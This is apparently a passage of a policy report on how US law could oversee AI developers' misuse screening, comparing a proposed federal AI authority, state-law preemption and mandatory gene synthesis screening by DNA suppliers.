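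Some proposals for a federal AI authority compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something the company does after the drug leaves the factory, but a financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal controls fail. Misuse screening is more like those controls. A supervisor responsible for the whole company could examine classifiers, staffing, account bans and referrals together, even if every model had passed its tests.

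The paper doesn't settle what that supervisor should require. It focuses on new and very large risks, and notes that fraud and child sexual abuse material are already illegal. A statute could adopt the paper's test for which companies to cover and still impose duties only for catastrophic risk. It would then miss the same shootings and frauds as New York's law. To cover them, the statute would also have to extend its duties beyond catastrophic risk.

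A spending threshold would also exclude the publisher of the novelist's writing app, which may hold the only readable logs, and a small company that hosts someone else's open-weight model. Covering them might require a second, lighter set of duties for businesses that give the public access to a powerful model. Those duties would bring back some of the burden that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare smaller companies.

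### The case against a new authority

Developers release new models every few months, while agencies can take years to approve a product. Sexton, who supports mandatory review, admits that the Food and Drug Administration can take decades if the rules are too strict. A new authority would also start slowly, because Congress would have to pass a law before it could hire staff or write regulations. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules, but agencies often miss such deadlines.

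Supporters of a new authority can reply that the current system causes delays too. The broad release of GPT-5.6 was delayed by 12 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and neither company could look up what it had to do. Congress could also set a deadline for each decision and let the model go on sale if the authority missed the deadline. That would protect developers from delay but might allow the release of a dangerous model that an understaffed agency hadn't finished testing.

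Another objection is that developers or politicians might capture the authority. Developers have most of the experts and would be likely future employers of its staff. The James Madison Institute, which opposes a federal choke point, warns that even a well-intended one will become a tool of political power for a later administration. It prefers voluntary testing, which requires no new law and in which Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024.

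Sexton responds that the government already has a veto over releases and that a statute could limit it. Conner would require public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to reverse an order. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it follows a transparent and fair process set by statute. Large developers may have a commercial reason to support such a law, because their competitors would have to follow it too.

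The First Amendment might require some of these protections anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censorship board had to decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a court and carry the burden of justifying a ban. If courts treat a model's answers as protected speech, a licensing agency could face similar requirements, few of which the June order would have met.

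The objection about expertise is probably the most serious one while an authority is new. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically and wants at least $100 million a year. Even a larger CAISI would start with people who know how to test models, and would need others who can judge a violent threat, protect private conversations and investigate a company that conceals its mistakes. Without them, an authority might simply accept what developers told it.

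Giving the work to an existing agency doesn't avoid this problem, as the Fable 5 order shows. Commerce had decades of experience with export controls, but it acted on a jailbreak it had not systematically evaluated. A new authority could at least take over CAISI's staff and its working relationships with developers.

Most of these objections are about the power to stop a model's release, which overseeing misuse screening doesn't require. While a model stayed on the market, an authority could inspect a sample of flags, question reviewers and fine the company for neglecting its safeguards. Delay would then matter less and political abuse would do less damage, although the authority would still need good staff and strict limits on reading users' conversations.

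### Overriding the states

Congress would also have to decide whether a federal system would replace state laws or add to them. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considers burdensome state regulation of AI. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the order directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a single national framework that would override conflicting state laws. The final version limited that request, including by making an exception for child safety laws.

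The order doesn't repeal any state law, and the president can't repeal one alone. DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step the administration took. The FTC's claim that its authority overrides some state AI laws is one such step, and the claim's legal basis is weak.

The White House sent Congress its recommendations for a statute on March 20, 2026. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026) describes one request, to leave states free to enforce general laws that protect children. The White House also asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" in its rules on children's safety. If Congress applied that approach more widely, it could also weaken lawsuits over chatbots' role in violence.

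The FRONTIER Act is more specific about what it would override. Its sponsors name California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers would have one set of rules and one place to send incident reports. But the states would lose laws that already exist or are about to take effect, while the federal rules that would replace them haven't been written and the under secretary hasn't been appointed. The bill also has no whistleblower protections, so employees in California could lose those they have under SB 53.

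Congress could avoid that gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal rules were ready. It would still need to specify whether it was overriding only frontier safety laws or also negligence and consumer-protection claims. The Tumbler Ridge families and California's attorney general rely on those older kinds of law, and a broadly worded override could end their cases without giving any federal agency the job of checking how developers screen their users.

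## Gene synthesis screening and sector regulators

Someone planning a biological attack with a chatbot's help still needs physical materials, so a government can regulate the suppliers of those materials instead of the AI developer. Sector regulators, which each oversee one industry such as laboratories or banks, mostly work this way. The legal category they use is the supplier or operator of something risky. Gene synthesis, the business of making DNA to order, is a good test of this approach because its leading companies already screen their customers and orders.

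### How a supplier screens an order

When a university researcher orders a piece of viral DNA for a vaccine study, the supplier verifies her identity and uses software to compare her order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the supplier investigates the customer, her institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes from the point of view of a company that sells DNA and says this process is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

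An AI developer's classifiers and reviewers work in a similar order, but the DNA supplier has an easier job. It judges a specific product, while a developer has to guess what someone will do from what they type. The supplier also needs a delivery address, and it can hold an order for several days while it asks questions, whereas chatbot users expect an answer in seconds.

An order can sometimes be screened without anyone reading it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that SecureDNA, a free screening system, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. This protects customers' commercial secrets and keeps people from using the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

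### Twenty years from advice to a funding rule

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common screening standards and a requirement that federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that met them. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because it would be easier to update than a statute and would need no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the guidance in 2010. During the public consultation, some people asked for a way to appeal a supplier's refusal to fill an order. HHS declined on the grounds that companies already reserved the right to refuse orders for many reasons.

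HHS revised its advice on screening synthetic DNA and RNA in *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The new version, still voluntary, also covered buyers, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

The White House's 2024 framework was the first to include a consequence for suppliers that didn't comply. From April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that followed it, though suppliers could simply declare that they did. On May 5, 2025, days after this requirement was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order requiring a replacement framework within 90 days. The order also called for a strategy to cover research without federal funding.

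The replacement was 15 months late, and in the meantime people disagreed about which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues write that the order had rescinded the 2024 framework, and that some researchers thought the 2023 guidance no longer applied either. But in October 2026, Ram warned companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter stage of the 2024 framework would begin on October 13, and that the promised guidance for it had not appeared.

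The White House issued its new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, use approved screening software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers must generally block any job that approved software hasn't authorized.

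The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, will write the standards and test whether the screening works by posing as a malicious customer. No US agency is now legally required to run its own tests of whether chatbot screening works.

The penalties depend on federal funding. A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. False statements about compliance may also lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act. But the policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers or suppliers that sell only to them. Those buyers do an estimated 25 percent of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

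The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation. NIST's part depends on available funding. According to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is not sure NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time.

Suppliers were already supposed to report suspicious orders they couldn't resolve. Under the new policy, the approved screening services will send flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. NIST has yet to standardize the procedures. If a flag alone is enough, a vaccine researcher could be reported to the FBI before anyone asks her what the DNA is for.

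### Which department Congress would put in charge

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would close the gap for private buyers. It would have the commerce secretary require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Providers would face audits, and civil penalties could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

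Biosecurity rules are now scattered across the government, as Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) notes, and this is one reason to change who is in charge. The Commerce Department is a sensible choice because it contains NIST and already controls exports of dangerous genetic material. It could write the rules, test the software and monitor what crosses the border, while HHS has mainly issued advice on screening.

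A House bill, H.R. 10197, also aims to secure gene synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". It has been with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge it with the Senate bill, have the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year, and let NIST test the screening systems.

The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) would put NIST in charge without creating a regulator. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says the bill would improve biosecurity "without regulation", by supporting voluntary standards. The bill is the only one of the three to have passed a chamber. The House approved it in July 2026, and it is now with the Senate's commerce committee, according to BillTrack50. It would authorize $5 million a year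 for NIST, money that could help with the November policy if Congress appropriated it.

Legislators in California and New York have introduced their own screening bills. Gammack supports the aim of California's bill but prefers a national law because DNA crosses state lines easily. His industry is unusual in asking for regulation. Suppliers that skip screening can win orders from those that screen, so responsible companies want the same costs to apply to everyone.

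### Britain and the European Union

The UK's science and technology department issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask for updated details every 18 months. Buyers' responsibilities include keeping records of sensitive orders for at least three years.

The European Commission proposed a binding law, the EU Biotech Act, in December 2025. It would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever pays for the research. According to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, national authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. They expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. It would cover much more than the US policy, but the 27 member states might enforce it with differing skill and commitment.

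Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could still spread abroad, because US buyers account for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Only foreign suppliers that want those customers would have to screen.

### How well the screening works

In 2024, three researchers tested 38 suppliers with orders related to the 1918 influenza virus, which the US government strictly controls. They designed the orders to challenge the suppliers' screening, and 36 suppliers were willing to fill them. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a shared screening protocol.

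The consortium called the study misleading, saying that its members knew the orders were linked to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had screened both the customers and the sequences correctly. That makes the study weaker evidence about what a stranger could buy. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for mandatory screening, cites other tests in which several US companies shipped fragments of controlled viruses without asking the buyer any questions.

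In October 2025, a second experiment showed that AI tools for designing proteins could produce dangerous sequences that some screening programs missed. The team, which included scientists from Microsoft and two large DNA suppliers, helped develop a patch, and the updated software caught all but 3 percent in a second attempt. Epstein and colleagues describe both results. The second is an encouraging sign that screening can improve quickly once someone finds a weakness, but experts had to look for it and companies had to install the fix.

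Practice also varies between suppliers. A 2024 interview study of 18 companies found that they differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they checked its performance. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so.

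These studies measure whether screening catches test orders, not how many attacks it has prevented or how often it delays harmless research. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK-focused estimate that screening yields roughly £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a rare and terrible attack.

Still, DNA screening has a public target that outsiders could test, which chatbot screening lacks. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A regulator could set similar targets for AI developers' classifiers, though it would be harder to agree on the correct classification for a conversation than for a sequence.

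### What sector regulators can demand of an AI developer

Suppose a chatbot user spends a month asking how to make a virus more contagious, and the developer closes the account without telling anyone. No US biosecurity, health or infrastructure agency has clear power to inspect that decision or require the developer to refer the case.

The Federal Select Agent Program comes closest in subject. It requires government authorization to possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, including some of their genetic material. An AI developer would need authorization to keep those materials in its own laboratory, but not to have a model that discusses them.

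In July 2026 the government also adopted a policy against high-risk life-sciences research. It applies to researchers, their institutions and the agencies that fund them, and works mainly through funding conditions, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the policy does not prohibit developing computational models that could help design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern", such as a hostile country, is involved. A White House group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, but that role doesn't give the group authority over a company's reviewers.

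Other agencies' work has less to do with misuse screening. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease, so it might review whether a medical chatbot gives patients safe advice, but that would tell it little about users who want to hurt people. The Department of Homeland Security regulated security at facilities with dangerous chemicals until Congress let the program expire in July 2023. Two bills from September 2026 would give the department and its cybersecurity agency more work protecting biotechnology companies and genetic data from attack, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. The bills would not make AI developers responsible for finding attackers.

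Agencies have some indirect influence. A health department that buys AI services could write screening requirements into the contract. A developer that takes federal money for its own biology research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Commerce's export controls on Anthropic's models set no general rule on screening. S. 3741 would require a review of federal biosecurity powers, which could identify chatbot screening as a gap, but the executive branch could fill that gap only as far as existing law allowed.

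### The case for controlling the supplier

A DNA supplier's check applies equally to customers who got help from ChatGPT, from an open-weight model on a private computer, or from a textbook, whereas OpenAI can screen only the use of its own models.

Supplier checks also intrude on far fewer people. If the novelist asks a chatbot about engineered viruses for her next thriller, no DNA company will check her, because she isn't buying DNA. The customers that suppliers do check are mostly scientists, who are used to explaining their work and usually have an institution to vouch for them. A reviewer trained in biology also has a specific order to assess.

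The law is also simpler for gene synthesis. Governments have long restricted who may buy or hold dangerous goods, and a sale of DNA raises fewer free-speech and privacy problems than a private conversation. Regulators already have suitable legal tools, including funding conditions and export controls.

Heads of the major AI companies have signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory, according to HEAL Security. They have an interest in a safeguard that another industry would pay for and operate. But biosecurity experts and critics of AI also signed the letter, and the argument for mandatory screening doesn't depend on the companies' motives.

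### Users and harms that no supplier sees

Supplier controls fail when someone can cause harm without using a regulated supplier. The table compares what existing checks could catch with what an AI developer might see.

| Planned harm | Supplier with a legal or voluntary check | What the AI developer might see first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with an engineered pathogen | DNA company | Weeks of questions before any order |
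| Shooting | Gun seller or licensing authority | A stated intention or target |
| Large-scale fraud | Bank | The scripts and the plan for using them |
| Malware | Often nobody | The request and the finished code |
| Fake sexual images of a real person | Often nobody | The request and the finished image |

In the last two rows, the model's output is the harmful thing. There may be no later purchase for anyone to stop, so the developer's screening is the control at the point where harm occurs.

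Regulating supply may not be enough to stop misuse. Canada licenses gun owners, but that didn't prevent the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA synthesis screening necessary but points out that it leaves other routes to biological harm open. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Each sector regulator also covers only part of a user's activity, while the developer can see his requests across sectors. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about pathogens in March, gives up, asks about explosives in May and writes malware in July. A DNA company might see one refused order and a chemical seller one odd inquiry, and neither would have much reason to call the police. The developer could see that he keeps changing methods while his target stays the same, but only if it keeps the logs and reviews them together. No sector regulator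 is responsible for checking whether the developer does this.

A developer could warn DNA companies about users it had banned for seeking help with pathogens, but no US rule requires this. Like warnings between AI developers, these warnings could harm users who were wrongly banned, but here a biologist could lose access to materials for her research. HHS's guidance gives her no way to appeal a supplier's refusal.
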